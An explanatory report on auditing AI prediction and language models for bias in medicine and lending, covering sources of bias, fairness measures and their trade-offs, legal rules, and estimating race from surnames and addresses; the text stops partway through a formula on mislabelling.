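# Auditing AI systems for bias from source data, model design and user input, in medicine and lending

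## How an AI system becomes biased and what an audit checks

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic error or disadvantage that falls on one group of people more than on others. A bias audit examines a system for such errors and disadvantages. Hospitals use AI systems to estimate patients' risks and advise on how urgently someone needs care, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. In *Access Denied*, a study of what auditors can learn from limited data, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) distinguish third-party auditors, such as journalists and academics, from auditors employed or contracted by the organisation they examine.

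### Inaccurate and unfair

Every prediction model makes mistakes, but here they count as bias only when they affect some people more than others. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. They point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers. This is a statistical bias relative to the population, but whether it also breaks a moral or legal standard needs a separate argument.

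An output can be inaccurate without being unfair. A model that overstates every patient's risk of infection by the same amount wastes nurses' time, but no group fares worse than another. Unfair outputs can also be accurate. Suppose that men default on loans slightly more often than women. A lender that feeds each applicant's sex into its model gets better predictions but breaks US law, which forbids sex discrimination in credit. More often, the two problems occur together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that is profitable overall but turns down creditworthy minority applicants because its data reflect past discrimination by neighbourhood.

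Not every gap between groups is unfair. Older people get more lung cancer, so a model that flags more of them may be right. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) treats a gap in performance as ethically significant only if it would systematically harm a group's treatment because of who they are and not because of clinical need.

### How a system reaches a result

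Most of the systems in this field are prediction models. To build one, a lender starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. It also holds a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the model produces a score, say an 8% chance of default, which the lender compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, this applicant gets the loan. A hospital's model works the same way, with laboratory results among the features and a diagnosis as the label.

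A model that fits the labels "as closely as possible" does so across the whole set of records, so it can still be wrong more often about a small group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 borrowers belong to a majority and 100 to a minority. A model that is wrong about 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority makes 75 mistakes and is 92.5% accurate overall. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would think the model is good and miss the higher error rate for the minority.

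A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes its reply to a message piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from an enormous body of writing. Its input is everything in the message, including a name, a spelling mistake or an anxious tone, rather than a fixed list of features. Its decision is part of the reply, such as advice to visit a clinic. Because chance usually affects the choice of words, the same message can get different answers on different runs. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, which compares language models with physicians, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each model each case three times and took the majority answer.

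### Where bias enters

Bias can enter through the source data, through the design of the model and through what the user types. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, a review of 467 studies, give a clear medical case of the first two:

- Source data: collections of skin images contain too few pictures of dark skin, and models that learn from them diagnose darker-skinned patients less accurately.
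- Design: the MELD score, which helps to decide who receives a liver transplant, applies one standard for creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) to both sexes, although women typically have less of it, and so underestimates kidney trouble in women.
- User input: Gourabathina and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy in its advice on what care patients needed when the description of the patient became more emotional or colloquial.

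The drop in GPT-4o's accuracy becomes bias if some groups write in the style that causes it, or if the same change of style lowers accuracy more for one group. A study reported by MIT News in *LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* found evidence of the second problem. Non-clinical changes in wording altered the advice for female patients more often, so models wrongly told a higher share of women not to seek care.

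The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists "bias in, bias out", the idea that bias comes only from data, among the field's myths. Developers also introduce bias when they choose a type of model that suits one group's patterns better, or when they tune a model for overall accuracy. It is not always clear whether a bias comes from the data or the design. *AI Auditing*, a University of Pennsylvania lecture by Head and Metaxa, summarises a well-known case in which developers used health spending as a proxy (a stand-in variable) for health need. Black patients turned out to be sicker than white patients with the same score. Spending would be the wrong choice of label even if the spending figures were correct.

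### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Auditors often use two concepts from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which law or ethics forbids unjustified differences between groups. Disparate impact is an unjustified disparity that results from a rule that does not mention the attribute. The Congressional Research Service, in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case about a company whose job criteria disproportionately screened out Black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance.

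A statistical disparity alone is not enough to win such a case. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the steps with an employer who requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall. Applicants must first show that this particular rule excludes far more women than men. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rule, such as workers needing to reach the shelves. The applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need, such as providing step stools. In a case about an AI system, the model is equivalent to the height rule, and the alternative is another model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity.

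The law on disparate impact differs between medicine and lending. Private plaintiffs cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI, the statute on race and national origin that covers federally funded health programmes. In consumer lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002* that an April 2026 rule removed disparate impact from its credit regulation. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports a lawsuit against that change.

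Deleting race or sex from the features does not solve either problem, because other features can act as proxies. Ferrara adds that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another. Approval rates can then be equal even though members of the group still face a different decision logic, which an auditor who checks only those rates will miss.

### Two families of test

An outcome test compares decisions or predictions with what later happened to people in each group. For example, among patients who developed an infection, an auditor might calculate the share in each group that the model had flagged. In a similar test in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates for Black and white defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Outcome tests are limited because nobody knows whether a rejected loan applicant would have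 repaid, and because two people with similar records may differ in ways the auditor cannot see.

In a counterfactual test, the auditor creates cases that differ only in a person's stated or implied identity and checks whether the output changes. This isolates the effect of identity from hidden differences between people. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that gives everyone the same bad advice passes. Clinical researchers have rarely used this approach. Liu and colleagues counted 435 studies with measures that compare groups and only 20 with measures of individual fairness, the category that includes counterfactual measures.

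Audits for bias are older than AI. Head and Metaxa date them to the 1940s, when activists visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. Researchers later sent matched pairs of actors to apply for homes and jobs. But no two actors match in every respect, the actors know what the study is for, and hiring them is expensive. Correspondence studies, which British researchers were running by 1970, replaced the actors with written applications.

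In the best-known correspondence study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates for names much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped names that didn't clearly suggest the intended race. Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials also helped résumés with white-sounding names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. The rate for résumés with Black-sounding names rose from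 6.2% to 6.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most employers in the experiment called nobody back. Employers favoured white applicants in 8.4% of all advertisements and Black applicants in 3.5%, and the difference between those figures is the evidence of discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a callback is not a job, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that many Black applicants do not have a distinctive name. The problems with names also apply when an auditor uses them to test a language model. However, the auditor can give the model the identical case twice, changing only the name. The economists had to compare averages over different résumés because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would have become suspicious.

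### What access allows

Which tests an auditor can run depends on what the organisation hands over.

An auditor who can submit cases but see only the system's outputs has what is often called black-box access. This is enough to run counterfactual tests and to compare how often groups get a favourable result, though the number of samples needed for the comparison depends on how detailed the outputs are. In one case in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an audit needed 2,349 samples on average when the auditor saw only yes-or-no decisions and 708 when the auditor saw logits, the raw numbers behind the model's probabilities. In an easier case, the figures were 191 and 77. However, an audit of logits measures a proxy for the gap between groups in actual decisions.

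Auditors can run outcome tests on decision records if the records show what happened after each decision and which group each person belongs to. Even summary counts can be useful. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables of right and wrong decisions by group. The institute's figures then served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Individual records allow more detailed analysis, but poor records can mislead auditors. In a simulated audit with a true gap of seven percentage points between Black and white parolees, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500. If the records lack the model's outputs, the auditor can try to rebuild the model from a description of it, as the French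 organisation La Quadrature du Net did with a benefits algorithm.

An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model and its training data, can look for the causes of a disparity. The auditor can see which groups are missing from the data and what the label records, then retrain the model with a different label or without a suspect feature to see whether the disparity shrinks. Outsiders seldom get this access, and Zaccour and colleagues found very few such audits of public-sector algorithms. Documents about how the developers built and tested the system are a partial substitute.

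### The order of an audit

An auditor with full access would work in roughly this order; one with outputs only has to skip the inspection of data and design.

1. Choose the fairness measure. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are different aims, and a model can meet one and fail the other.
2. Find out who belongs to which group and whether each group has enough cases. Ferrara found that standard measures often report violations in small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, that are mostly noise.
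3. Check the source data for missing people, faulty measurements and labels that record the wrong thing.
4. Check the design, including the features, the choice of label and the threshold.
5. If the system is a prediction model, run outcome tests on patient or loan records.
6. If it is a language model, reword the input while the person stays the same, then change only the person's identity.
7. Run identical inputs again to learn how often the answer changes by chance, and only then decide how much of the measured difference is bias.

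## Choosing a fairness measure for the decision

A fairness measure is a quantity, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, that an auditor calculates for each group and compares between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens. To choose one, the auditor needs to know what the decision is, whom it affects, whether it benefits or burdens them, and whom each kind of error harms.

### From "is it fair?" to a number

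Suppose a hospital's model flags patients for a cancer scan. A flag is mainly a benefit because it can lead to earlier treatment. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) points out that missed cases and false alarms do different harm. A missed case may delay diagnosis and treatment, while a false alarm may cause anxiety and unnecessary tests. If the hospital considers missed cases worse, the auditor can assess fairness to women by comparing true positive rates, to see whether the model flags the same share of women with cancer as of men with cancer.

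In lending, a flag usually hurts the applicant, because the model flags people who seem likely to default and the lender turns them down. A false positive denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, so the auditor compares false positive rates. Missed defaulters mostly cost the lender money, although a borrower who can't repay suffers too.

### Six measures on the same 2,000 people

Imagine two groups of 1,000 people. In Group A, 200 people have the outcome that the model predicts, a base rate of 20%. In Group B, 100 people have it, a base rate of 10%. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, which gives these counts:

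| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, have the outcome | 160 | 80 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, do not have it | 80 | 90 |
| False negatives (FN): not flagged, have it | 40 | 20 |
| True negatives (TN): not flagged, do not have it | 720 | 810 |

Five of the six common measures follow from these counts. Calibration also needs the model's scores.

| Measure | What the auditor compares | Groups A and B |
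|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | 24% and 17% |
| Adverse impact ratio | protected group's rate of favourable decisions ÷ reference group's rate | 0.71 or 0.92, depending on what a flag means |
| Equal opportunity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80% and 80% |
| Equalised odds | TP ÷ (TP + FN), and also FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 80% and 80%; 10% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 67% and 47% |
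| Calibration within groups | whether, at every score s, a share s of each group has the outcome | depends on the scores |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, protects a group's share of a benefit. It needs no outcome data, so biased labels can't distort it. But it doesn't account for who needs or qualifies for the benefit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that a decision-maker could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. They also object that a perfect model fails it whenever base rates differ. Here, a perfect model would flag 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B.

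The adverse impact ratio makes the same comparison by dividing the lower rate of favourable decisions by the higher one. Auditors often treat a value below 0.8 as a warning, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The result for the same set of flags depends on which decision counts as favourable. If a flag gets people into a care programme, Group B is worse off and its ratio is 17 ÷ 24, or 0.71, which fails the rule. If a flag means that a lender refuses a loan, Group A is worse off and its ratio is 76 ÷ 83, or 0.92, which passes.

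Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires a model to correctly identify the same share of positive cases in every group. They count repayment as the positive outcome in lending, so borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. If the model's label is default instead, the same requirement means equal false positive rates, and an auditor who copies the formula without checking the label will measure the wrong error. Equalised odds also limits the other kind of error, by requiring both the true positive and false positive rates to match across groups. Both measures inherit any bias in the label, and neither shows a doctor how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition.

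Under predictive parity, a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group, so a nurse can respond to it in the same way whoever the patient is. The measure doesn't count the people the model misses. If a model flagged only 45 people in Group B, 30 of them correctly, its share of correct flags would match Group A's 67%, but it would miss 70 of the 100 people in Group B who need help.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. The usual argument for it, given in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026), is that if the same score means a higher risk in one group than in the other, decisions that rely on the score are less justified for one of them, and decision-makers have a reason to treat the groups differently. However, a calibrated model may not distinguish between people in the same group. If 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B have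 a disease, a model that gives everyone their group's rate as a score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the patients within either group.

Calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity once a hospital applies a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%, the flagged patients in one group all have a 40% risk, and those in the other all have a 15% risk. Even if every score is right, 40% of flags are correct in one group and 15% in the other. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) finds that this problem remains even when the scores are people's true probabilities. A gap in predictive parity therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

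### Why the measures conflict

The model in the example satisfies equalised odds and detects the outcome equally well in both groups. Yet 67% of its flags are correct in Group A and only 47% in Group B, because Group B has fewer people with the outcome and more people without it who could be wrongly flagged.

To see this in general, write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of its flags that are correct. In a group of N people, the model produces N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. Therefore:

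PPV = (p × TPR) ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Setting this equal to the ratio of false to true positives and solving for FPR gives an identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. To raise Group B's PPV to 67% while still finding 80% of cases, the model's FPR for that group would have to be 4.4%, less than half of Group A's. With an FPR of 10%, reaching a PPV of 67% would require a TPR of 180%, which is impossible.

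The identity implies Chouldechova's impossibility result: when base rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The one exception is a model with no false positives, since every flag is then correct in both groups.

This result explained a dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica examined. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that its high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because the groups had different recorded reoffending rates. In the data on 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova analysed, the rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants,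 so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Matching the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would have meant missing about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It combines calibration within groups with two "balance" conditions. The average score must be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

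The example shows why. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then 800x + 200y = 200 in Group A, and 900x + 100y = 100 in Group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The proof applies whether the scores come from doctors, loan officers or algorithms.

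*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict, outside special cases. In the example, equal error rates produced flag rates of 24% and 17%. Achieving demographic parity by raising Group B's rate to 24% would take 70 more flags. At most 20 of them could be correct, because only 20 people in Group B with the outcome remain unflagged.

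### How much the conflict matters in practice

An impossibility theorem rules out exact equality, but an auditor mostly wants to know how big the gaps are. Elzayn and Goldin worked out how the gaps relate to each other. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, they showed that:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance in scores = mean squared error × difference in group make-up

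Here, imbalance means the difference in average score between people in the two groups who have the same outcome. The last term is one group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who don't. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". A change to a model that doesn't affect its accuracy can only move unfairness from one term on the left to the other, and in their experiments many fairness interventions largely did that. A more accurate model has a smaller total. But the terms are weighted averages in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a small total can hide large gaps at particular scores.

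Elzayn and Goldin cite experiments by Bell and colleagues in which a model could satisfy several fairness measures at once if the researchers tolerated small gaps, especially when the model was accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that even approximate agreement requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Some real problems are close enough to one of those cases for the remaining gaps to be tolerable, which helps to reconcile the two findings. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie identify the largest sets of measures that a model can satisfy together.

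*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that keeps the scores calibrated and equalises error rates only in the final decisions. This usually requires a different threshold for each group, which would be disparate treatment in US lending. The paper itself shows that predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so with an imperfect model the groups' base rates would have to converge. That is conceivable for borrowers, who have some control over whether they repay, but not for patients with cancer.

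### Measures for four kinds of decision

For a screening tool, the main concern is usually missed cases, so true positive rates come first. The auditor should report false positive rates next to them, at the threshold the clinic uses, because a model can find more cases in one group just by flagging more of its members. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) argues that equal error rates are more actionable in clinical settings than equal flag rates or calibration. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, say the choice depends on the intended clinical use and focus on calibration. These positions are closer than they look, because each measure suits a different use of the model. If a clinic acts on a flag, error rates matter more because patients are affected by whether the flag was right. Calibration matters more if doctors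 read the risk itself, as they do when guidelines recommend treatment above a 7.5% or 20% risk of heart disease, because a score that overstates one group's risk will lead to unnecessary treatment in that group.

A scarce care programme is different because a place for one patient is a place denied to another. Equal shares for each group would be unfair if one group is sicker. *RISED* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates demographic parity from need-based fairness, in which predictions track how ill people are and not how much care they have managed to get. The auditor can check this in two ways. One is to compare selection rates among patients with the same level of need, a measure called conditional statistical parity:

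selected patients in group A at need level w ÷ all patients in group A at need level w = the same ratio in group B

The other check is whether patients with the same score are equally ill. Both checks need a record of illness that doesn't depend on access to care. If the only label is health spending, a model can be perfectly calibrated to it and still pass over sicker patients who had trouble seeing a doctor. A similar principle applies in liver transplantation, where Liu and colleagues describe fairness as priority by medical urgency, with equal decision rates across groups. Radiologists, by contrast, emphasise equal error rates.

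For loan approval, the adverse impact ratio is the easiest measure to start with, because it needs only the lender's decisions. It can't show whether a gap in approval rates reflects real differences in risk. Equal opportunity comes closer to what applicants care about, but it requires knowing who would have repaid, including people who never got a loan.

Hardt and colleagues estimated what each measure would cost a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 linked to later defaults on any account. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender's best policy with no fairness requirement set a separate threshold for each racial group. The other policies earned these shares of its profit:

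| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used the same threshold for every group, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it considerably harder to qualify than other good borrowers. Under demographic parity, they found it easier. Equalised odds was expensive for the lender because its predictions for every group could be no more accurate than those for the group whose defaults were hardest to predict.

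The percentages don't predict results for a modern lender. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account, a broad definition that made the differences between measures easier to see. At the common cutoff score of 620, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. US lenders also couldn't lawfully set thresholds by race, but they can look for a different model with a smaller gap, and an auditor can use race to measure that gap. Checking whether loans to each group are equally profitable requires a separate test.

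Loan pricing has no single yes-or-no decision, so an adverse impact ratio doesn't fit well. If the interest rate rises with predicted risk, calibration within groups is the natural starting point. If borrowers with a predicted default risk of 8% default 8% of the time in one group but 5% of the time in the other, the second group is paying for risk it doesn't pose. But calibrated prices can also seem unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that when default rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores can't have the same average in both groups among borrowers who repay and also among those who default. Reliable borrowers in the group with more defaults may then pay more than equally reliable borrowers in the other group. An auditor of prices should report that price gap as well as calibration.

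An auditor cannot tell from any of these measures why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two hypothetical cases. In one, the best score combines a relevant feature with race or a proxy for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but the scores, outcomes and group memberships have the same statistical pattern in both, so any measure that uses only those three gives the same result.

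### What a review of clinical measures found

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, reviewed fairness measures proposed for medicine. They screened 820 records, included 42 papers and found 63 measures, only 19 of which were designed for health care. Fairness measures mostly come from computer science, where researchers often test them on problems such as credit scoring or predicting reoffending, and many have never been properly tested on medical data.

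Of the 63 measures, 48 compare a model's performance between groups, which relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. Thirty-three depend on a threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason. Only subgroup net benefit was designed to capture whether using the model improves decisions for patients.

The review's decision tree starts with the labels. If they are an acceptable record of patients' health, the auditor can compare performance. If they may reflect unequal access to care, the auditor should use measures that don't rely on them, such as demographic parity. The auditor then decides whether to examine probabilities or yes-or-no classifications. If comparing performance, the auditor also decides which aspect of it matters.

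Matos and colleagues recommend only three measures, each with a condition:

- Conditional statistical parity, if the factor that justifies different rates, such as another illness, doesn't interact with the protected attribute.
- Equal AUROC, if the auditor also checks calibration. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't.
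- Subgroup net benefit, if there is a clear account of how the model's decisions help patients.

They advise caution with demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity and measures of calibration, and want a calibration plot for every group. They call equalised odds inadvisable despite its popularity, mainly because it combines two error rates into one result that is hard to interpret. They accept reporting the two rates separately when both matter and the threshold makes sense. They also warn that the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact in US law.

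Net benefit subtracts the harm of false alarms from the value of the cases found:

net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

The weight w is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, w is 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11, so nine false alarms cancel out one found case. In the worked example, net benefit is 0.151 in Group A and 0.070 in Group B, or about 15 and 7 found cases per 100 people after the deduction for false alarms. This gap mostly reflects the difference in base rates, so it is more useful to compare the model with flagging everyone, which would give a net benefit of 0.111 in Group A and zero in Group B. The model adds more in Group B (0.070) than in Group A (0.040), even though Group B's net benefit is lower.

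Matos and colleagues also question whether equality is always the right goal. A hospital can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which helps nobody. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group. They also note that the importance of a gap can depend on the level of performance, since AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum can still leave one group benefiting much less than another, so an auditor who sets a minimum should also report the gap.

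### Is the choice a value judgement?

The impossibility results are the best argument that choosing a fairness measure is a value judgement. They prove that some measures conflict, but not which should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, applies this view. It calculates all the main measures, reports the trade-offs and leaves the institution to decide which violations are unacceptable.

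Not every choice of fairness measure is equally defensible. Some measures are wrong for a particular decision, as equal cancer referral rates for old and young patients would be. How much the measures conflict is a factual question, and sometimes a better model makes the conflict small enough to ignore.

In *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026) propose that clinical governance bodies settle conflicts by choosing whatever causes the least clinical harm. They offer no data on how well this works, but it is a sensible rule for a hospital. Applying it still requires value judgements, because someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth one found case (expressed by w in the net benefit formula) and whether harm to a group that already gets worse care should count for more.

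Facts about the decision can therefore rule out some fairness measures, but they often leave more than one. The organisation responsible for the decision should choose among those left and give its reasons before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it could defend the model in the worked example by reporting equalised odds, and a critic could condemn the same model by reporting predictive parity.

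## Finding out who belongs to which group and how many cases are needed

Fairness measures compare groups, so an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to and needs enough people in each group. Lenders often don't know which group a person belongs to. Hospitals usually have some record of race and sex, but a small group may include only a few patients with a given disease.

### Why group data are missing or wrong

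In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race or sex for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. This restricts the data needed to test those loans for fairness. Mortgages are the main exception. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 1975 law requires mortgage lenders to report and publish data on individual loans, partly to help identify discrimination.

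Asking people to volunteer their group membership may not yield much data. The Paycheck Protection Program, which gave US small businesses forgivable loans during the COVID-19 pandemic, invited borrowers to state their race, but 83% left the question blank (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2022, *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program*).

Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, warn that race and ethnicity may be missing or incorrect in health records. Errors in administrative records generally can arise because staff guessed a person's race or ethnicity. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, cite evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to record a race that differs from the applicant's own answer when lender and applicant belong to different racial groups.

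An auditor can sometimes find self-reported race in other records. Chernenko and Scharfstein matched the owners of Florida restaurants to voter registrations, which include race, and found the owner's race for 56% of restaurants. In another study they cite, the race voters gave when registering matched the race on their mortgage applications 99% of the time. The labels are therefore accurate, but the sample may be unrepresentative, since registered voters may know more about government loan schemes than other owners do.

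### What EU law allows

EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may use only on narrow grounds. Sex and age are not on that list, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act adds a ground for bias testing. It lets the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, as are many medical devices that contain AI. The provider must:

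- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- pseudonymise the data, limit their reuse and control who can see them;
- keep them from other parties;
- delete them after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed them.

Because of the third condition, an outside auditor may have to write the test, let the provider run it and work from the resulting counts.

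In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary". It also proposed to delay the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Lawmakers can change these proposals, so an auditor should check the necessity test and the dates in the current consolidated Act before relying on the permission.

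### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When data on race are missing, US regulators and lenders often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that under federal guidelines, examiners should consider such methods for lenders that don't report mortgage data. BISG featured in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013, when regulators ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to consumers.

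The calculation combines two sources of census data. For each racial group r, it multiplies the share of people with surname s who belong to r by the share of all members of r who live in area g. It then divides by the total over all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 100%:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ sum over all groups of P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 73%.

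If Black people are four times as likely as White people to live in an area, but the country has five times as many White people as Black people, the area's White residents still outnumber its Black residents by five to four. An auditor who enters the area's racial make-up in place of P(g | r), the probability that a person of race r lives in area g, will get the wrong answer.

BISG assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. This isn't quite true, because relatives who share a name often live near each other, and *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that this causes systematic error. The census data are also flawed, because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

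The method also works better for some groups than for others. Surnames identify Hispanic and Asian Americans well. They are much less informative about Black Americans, many of whom share surnames with White Americans, largely because of slavery (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*). A variant called BIFSG also uses first names.

An auditor can give each person the most likely label or use the probabilities as weights, so the applicant above counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used weights to audit an online lender and rechecked their results with labels. Weighting avoids forcing uncertain cases into one group, but according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation*, weighted estimates based on BISG are biased too.

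BISG makes large errors at the individual level. Greenwald and colleagues compared it with self-reported race among Paycheck Protection Program borrowers. Of the borrowers identified as Black by either measure, 26% were identified by both, 46% only by BISG and 28% only by self-report. BISG therefore missed about half of the borrowers who reported being Black. Part of the error arose because the researchers assigned each person's race by a random draw using that person's BISG probabilities.

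Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, got better results for 1.85 million North Carolina voters by adding first names and choosing the most likely label. They report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Of the 433,825 Black voters, the method labelled 65% correctly and labelled 140,072, about a third, as White.

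### How wrong labels distort a measured gap

Mislabelling mixes the groups. If some people labelled Black are White, and some labelled White are Black, the two sets of people look more alike than the real groups do. Let a be the share of people labelled Black who are Black, and b the share of people labelled White who are Black. If mislabelled people fare like everyone else in their real group, then:

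measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

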